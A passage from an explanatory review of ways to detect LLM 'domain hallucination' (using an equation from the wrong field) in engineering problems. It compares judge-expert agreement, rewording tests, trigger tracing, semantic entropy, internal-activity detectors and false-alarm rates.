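An aerospace expert marked 62 of the answers independently. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the unweighted version, two markers who agree on 90% of answers when chance alone would give 60% have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75. The weighted version penalises a two-point disagreement more than a one-point disagreement.

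Agreement between the two reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.75 overall. It was 0.78 for formula selection and lowest for physical plausibility, at 0.68. On 7 of the 62 items, the reviewers differed by the full two points on at least one criterion, and a third reviewer decided the score.

These figures are respectable, but they come from a single expert. Without a second expert's marks, it is hard to tell whether 0.78 is as high as the agreement between human markers. The sample also provides little evidence about domain hallucination. If 1% of answers had this fault, a random sample of 62 would contain none about 54% of the time.

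In an earlier trial on three items, the judge had matched the expert much less closely, with an average score of 92.4 compared with the expert's 65.1. Most of that 27-point gap came from criteria other than formula selection, on which the judge averaged 2.00 and the expert 1.83. On unit consistency, they averaged 1.79 and 0.73. Zheng and colleagues credit the later improvement to better examples and a more structured prompt. The trial's figures also need caution because the expert's average for presentation is 2.22 on a scale that ends at 2.

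#### Right answers with poor reasoning

Marking only the final answer takes less work than also checking the method, but a wrong method can produce the right number. A stone that falls from rest covers ½gt² = 19.6 metres in two seconds. Someone who used gt, the formula for its speed, would also get 19.6. Checking the units would reveal the mistake, and so would changing the time to three seconds, when the formulas give 44.1 and 29.4.

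Zheng and colleagues counted how often a model's number was within 10% of the reference but its rubric score was below 70. The table gives percentages of scored items, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right answer, good reasoning | Right answer, poor reasoning | Share of right answers with poor reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4 | 12.6 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 62.1 | 14.3 | 19 |
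| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.6 | 14.3 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.3 | 9.5 | 40 |

An answer with the right equation and correct arithmetic can still count as "poor reasoning" here, because it would score only 65 if it earned no marks for plausibility, assumptions, interpretation or presentation. An answer that lost marks only for its equation would score 80 and count as well reasoned.

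An equation from another discipline will rarely give a number within 10% of the right one, so marking only the final answer should catch most domain hallucinations in numerical problems. This method is more likely to miss regime errors, such as the one in GPT-5.2's proof, which still reached the right conclusion. It cannot help with derivations that have no final number or new problems whose answers nobody knows.

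### Rewording the problem

A rewording test, like the one proposed for the wall-injection problem, requires someone who can recognise an answer from the wrong field, but it does not require a reference solution. To test a single phrase, a researcher could replace only "porous wall" with "wall that lets gas through" and collect 20 answers to each version, in separate conversations with the same settings. Someone who could not see which version produced each answer would then sort the answers by field, using categories fixed in advance.

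Suppose the original wording produced six answers from the wrong field and the new wording none. If the phrase made no difference, those six would be scattered at random among the 40 answers. The chance that all six would come from the original wording is

20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 × 15/35 ≈ 0.010

The opposite result would be just as unlikely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.02. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. Five to none would give p ≈ 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and four to none would give 0.11.

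Twenty answers per version are enough only if the error is common. Suppose the original wording led to the wrong field 10% of the time and the new wording never did. Detecting that difference would require at least five wrong-field answers from the original wording, which would occur in only about 4% of tests. With 100 answers per version, the test would detect it about 94% of the time.

The researcher should also try a version that keeps "porous wall" but rewords other parts of the problem, in case any change of wording has the same effect. Testing many phrases raises the chance of at least one false positive, which could be as high as 23% with five harmless phrases and a threshold of 0.05.

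An engineer checking a single answer can use a shorter version of this test. If two equivalent wordings lead to different governing equations, at least one solution is probably wrong. If both lead to Darcy's law, both may still be wrong, for example if the model associates gas passing through any wall with seepage.

### Tracing the words behind an error

A rewording test requires a guess about which phrase is to blame. Sun and colleagues developed a search that starts without one. Applied to the wall-injection problem, it would work as follows:

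1. The researcher chooses the output to explain, such as "Darcy's law".
2. Software makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with tokens that have similar internal representations. For the small model Olmo-7B, the nearest tokens to "born" include "died" and "founded", so a replacement often fits the grammar but changes the meaning.
3. The model answers every variant, and the software records whether the output appears.
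4. The software calculates each original token's association strength with the output. Suppose "porous" remains in 256 variants, of which 64 lead to Darcy's law, and the other 256 variants produce it 16 times. The rate is 25% with the word and 15.6% overall, so the association strength is log(25/15.6) ≈ 0.47.
5. The software keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens, tries adding each of the prompt's other tokens to them, and keeps the 20 best combinations. It repeats this step until longer combinations no longer score higher.

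Varying the rest of the prompt helps separate words that produce the error in many settings from words that matter only in one sentence. Sun and colleagues used a search to choose half of a prompt's tokens, then filled the gaps with random tokens or text from other language models. The original hallucination returned 46.5% of the time in Llama-70B, compared with 19.8% when the best standard method chose the tokens. In Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The comparison favours their search because it looks for words that reproduce the error, which is what the test measures, while the standard methods estimate each word's importance within the original prompt.

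Tracing explains an error that someone has already found, so it is a poor tool for finding new ones. It also requires the error to occur fairly often. If Darcy's law appeared in only 1% of the variants, the software would have about five cases to use in scoring every word.

Another difficulty is that randomly replacing words in a technical problem can change its correct answer. A summary of the wrong research paper stays wrong when the rest of the prompt changes, but Darcy's law may become the right equation once the heat shield and the boundary layer are gone. The search could then single out "porous" because the word is a good clue in most settings, rather than because it misleads the model in this one. Keeping the words that identify the field fixed would avoid some of these errors.

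### Hiding one word at a time

Zhang and colleagues look for words that a model has failed to use. When they asked the model Qwen-Chat for a famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada. Their method hides one token of the prompt at a time and compares the probabilities of the next token with and without it. For each plausible next token y, it calculates

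log [P(y, with the word) / P(y, without the word)]

Suppose "Yoshua" has a probability of 0.30 when the prompt contains "African" and 0.33 when it does not. The natural log of the ratio is about −0.10, so the word has hardly affected the answer. If the word had reduced the probability to 0.01, the log ratio would be about −3.5.

The method adds up the negative values and then adds a reward for tokens that become plausible only when the word is present. Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the total is confusing because the reward is for tokens that escape overshadowing, yet they interpret a positive total as a sign of overshadowing. Anyone reusing the method should first check the sign on examples with known answers.

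In tests on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, hiding words predicted hallucinations with an accuracy of 18% to 53%, depending on the task. It was right less than half the time in twelve of the fourteen comparisons. Asking the models beforehand whether they were confident in their answer had an accuracy of only 0% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often hiding words raised false alarms.

For the wall-injection problem, a researcher could hide "boundary layer" and see whether "Darcy" became more likely. No change would suggest that the model had ignored the phrase, but other words, such as "hypersonic", could have given it the same information. Hiding groups of related words would therefore be a fairer test. Because the method measures only the probability of the next token, the researcher would need to start the solution with something like "The governing equation is". Some commercial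 services do not provide these probabilities.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning, so that two phrasings of the same answer count as one. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the procedure: sample several answers, group those that imply each other, and calculate

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. For technical problems, grouping by governing equation would be a natural adaptation. If five of ten solutions used Darcy's law, three the wall balance and two the orifice equation, H would be about 1.03. If all ten used Darcy's law, H would be zero, the same as if all ten were correct.

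The method therefore cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes semantic entropy as a way to detect one subset of hallucinations, called confabulations.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much repeated errors weaken different detectors. It counted an error as consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. Each score is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

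| Detector | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy's performance collapses almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which every sample agreed. The declines in the other detectors are more informative, because they suggest that a consistent error also looks more like a correct answer in the model's probabilities and internal activity.

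Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Errors that varied became much rarer in larger models, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this pattern holds in current models, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

#### Asking a second model

Comparing answers from several models can reveal consistent errors, because different models often make different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. A comparison would also have drawn attention to the wall-injection problem, for which GPT-5.2, Opus and GLM-5 used three different equations, but it would not have shown which equation was right.

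The 9.6% comes from one pair of models answering short questions. Models trained on many of the same textbooks could all strongly associate porous materials with Darcy's law, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between engineers who worked independently.

#### When the right answer is still in view

A model may answer wrongly even though it gave the right answer some chance. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the step where each commits to an answer. In 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs, depending on the model, the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2.

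Resampling should often expose wrong-field errors. If each attempt had a 20% chance of reaching the right answer, ten independent attempts would include it at least once 89% of the time. But in 53% to 84% of cases, the correct concept had a probability below 0.2, so ten attempts might never include it. That range covers hallucinations in general, and choosing an equation may take several steps instead of one.

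### Confidence that comes from word associations

Detectors that rely on confidence may be weakest on errors caused by trigger words. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented biographies of 20,000 people to test a similar situation. They linked surnames to details such as a person's university and varied the strength of the link. At a strength of zero, surnames carried no information about the details. At 0.9, the surname determined the detail 90% of the time, and the detail was random otherwise.

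The researchers trained small models on these biographies and tried to detect their errors from output probabilities, attention and internal activity. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but nearly all did poorly at 0.9. A likely reason is that a guess based on the surname is then usually right, so the model's confidence is usually justified and its occasional wrong guesses look much like its right ones. Similarly, Darcy's law is often the right equation for flow through a porous material, so a model that used it by association might show no unusual uncertainty about the heat shield.

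Training models to say "I don't know" also worked less well when the link was strong. The models refused fewer questions about people who were not in their training data, and increasing their size from 100 million to 1 billion weights did not solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues then tested existing models on short factual questions. They estimated the association between a question and the model's answer from how often the people, places and things in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the answer. Stronger association went with higher self-rated confidence and more agreement among ten answers in a group of models that included GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. That could partly reflect real knowledge, since models should be confident about well-documented facts. But real knowledge less easily explains why, in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector became worse at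 separating right answers from wrong ones as the association grew, and most were barely better than guessing when it was strongest.

This is the closest evidence on whether confidence would reveal an error caused by a trigger word, and it is discouraging. But it concerns facts that a model must recall. In a derivation, a model can reconsider its equation as it works, which could be a useful sign of doubt.

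### Signals inside the model

A detector that reads a model's internal activity could in principle find an error that the written answer hides. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, came closest to testing this for a wrong field. He gave GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights, 15 prompts of each of three kinds:

- prompts with almost no context, such as "It is", which he expected to make the model drift towards generic words
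- prompts that fit two fields, such as "He studied the cell under the", which he expected to make it commit to one of them
- prompts with very rare technical combinations, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene", for which it would have no relevant knowledge

The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times. He represented each token as a vector, then measured the vector's magnitude and its similarity to clusters of related tokens. No measure reliably distinguished commitment to a field from drift, and differences were statistically significant in at most 3 of the 20 runs.

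Only the prompts with rare combinations stood out. The tokens that followed them had larger representations than those after the two-field prompts, and the difference was significant in 18 runs. However, the rare-combination prompts contain rare or made-up words, which could explain the difference if they led the model to choose rarer words itself.

The failure to detect commitment is weak evidence about domain hallucination. Korun did not check whether each prompt had produced the intended error, and many may not have. GPT-2 continued "The bank announced record levels of" with "deposits", which is a sensible reading, whereas GLM-5 answered from a field that conflicted with its prompt. Current models are also far larger than GPT-2 and may represent fields more distinctly.

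In Korun's analysis, treating each of the 900 tokens in a group as independent made significant results 4 to 16 times as common as treating each of the 15 prompts as one observation. Other tests could make a similar mistake, because 20 answers to one reworded problem can show that a phrase matters in that problem, but not that trigger words matter in general.

#### Detectors trained in one field

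*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* found that neuron detectors transfer poorly between fields, though the loss varies by field. A detector trained on general trivia scored 0.86 on trivia but 0.60 on school science questions. Detectors transferred best between science and law, scoring 0.72 from science to law and 0.70 from law to science. In one model, a detector trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually rated right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

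The study also tested whether the selected neurons cause hallucinations. Switching them off changed the hallucination rate by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons may still be useful for detecting hallucinations, but switching them off is unlikely to prevent the error.

It is unclear which field's detector would suit a domain hallucination. A detector trained on aerospace problems might be applied to activity typical of soil mechanics, which was absent from its training data. A more direct approach would be to train a classifier to identify the field from the model's internal activity. If it labelled the activity "soil mechanics" when the prompt specified heat shields, the mismatch would be a reason to check the answer. Users of closed models such as GPT and Claude could not run this classifier because they do not have access to the internal activity.

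### Choosing between the methods

The table compares how the methods might apply to wrong-field answers. Its entries are inferences from other kinds of error, except those for the judge and the checks on the two known answers.

| Method | What it needs | What it could catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit check | The units of every quantity | The orifice equation | Darcy's law and other equations with matching units |
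| Search for unsupplied quantities and objects | A complete problem statement | Both wrong answers | Borrowed equations that use only what the problem mentions |
| Answer-only marking | The correct number | Most wrong equations in numerical problems | Derivations, and wrong methods that give the right number |
| Automated judge | A reference solution and a capable model | Wrong equations, even with a right final answer | Errors the judge marks too generously |
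| Rewording test | Dozens of answers to each version | Errors that depend on the chosen phrase | Errors that survive the new wording |
| Trigger tracing | A known error and hundreds of runs | The words behind a frequent error | Rare errors |
| Hiding words | Token probabilities | Important words the model ignored | Ignored words whose meaning other words repeat |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same prompt | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
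| Second model | Access to a different model | Errors the models do not share | Shared associations |
| Internal classifier | The model's activity and labelled errors | Some repeated errors | Errors in fields absent from its training |

Because domain hallucination is probably rare in strong models, false alarms matter as much as missed errors. Suppose it affects 1 in 1,000 answers, and a check catches 90% of cases but also flags 5% of sound answers. In 1,000 answers, the check would raise an average of about 50 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

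Combining checks could make warnings considerably more reliable. If a second check had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, both would flag about 2.5 sound answers and 0.81 wrong-field answers in every 1,000. About one in four of these double warnings would be right. In practice, the two checks would probably share some mistakes. For example, an unusual but correct solution might introduce quantities that the problem did not supply and also differ from a second model's answer, so both checks would flag it.
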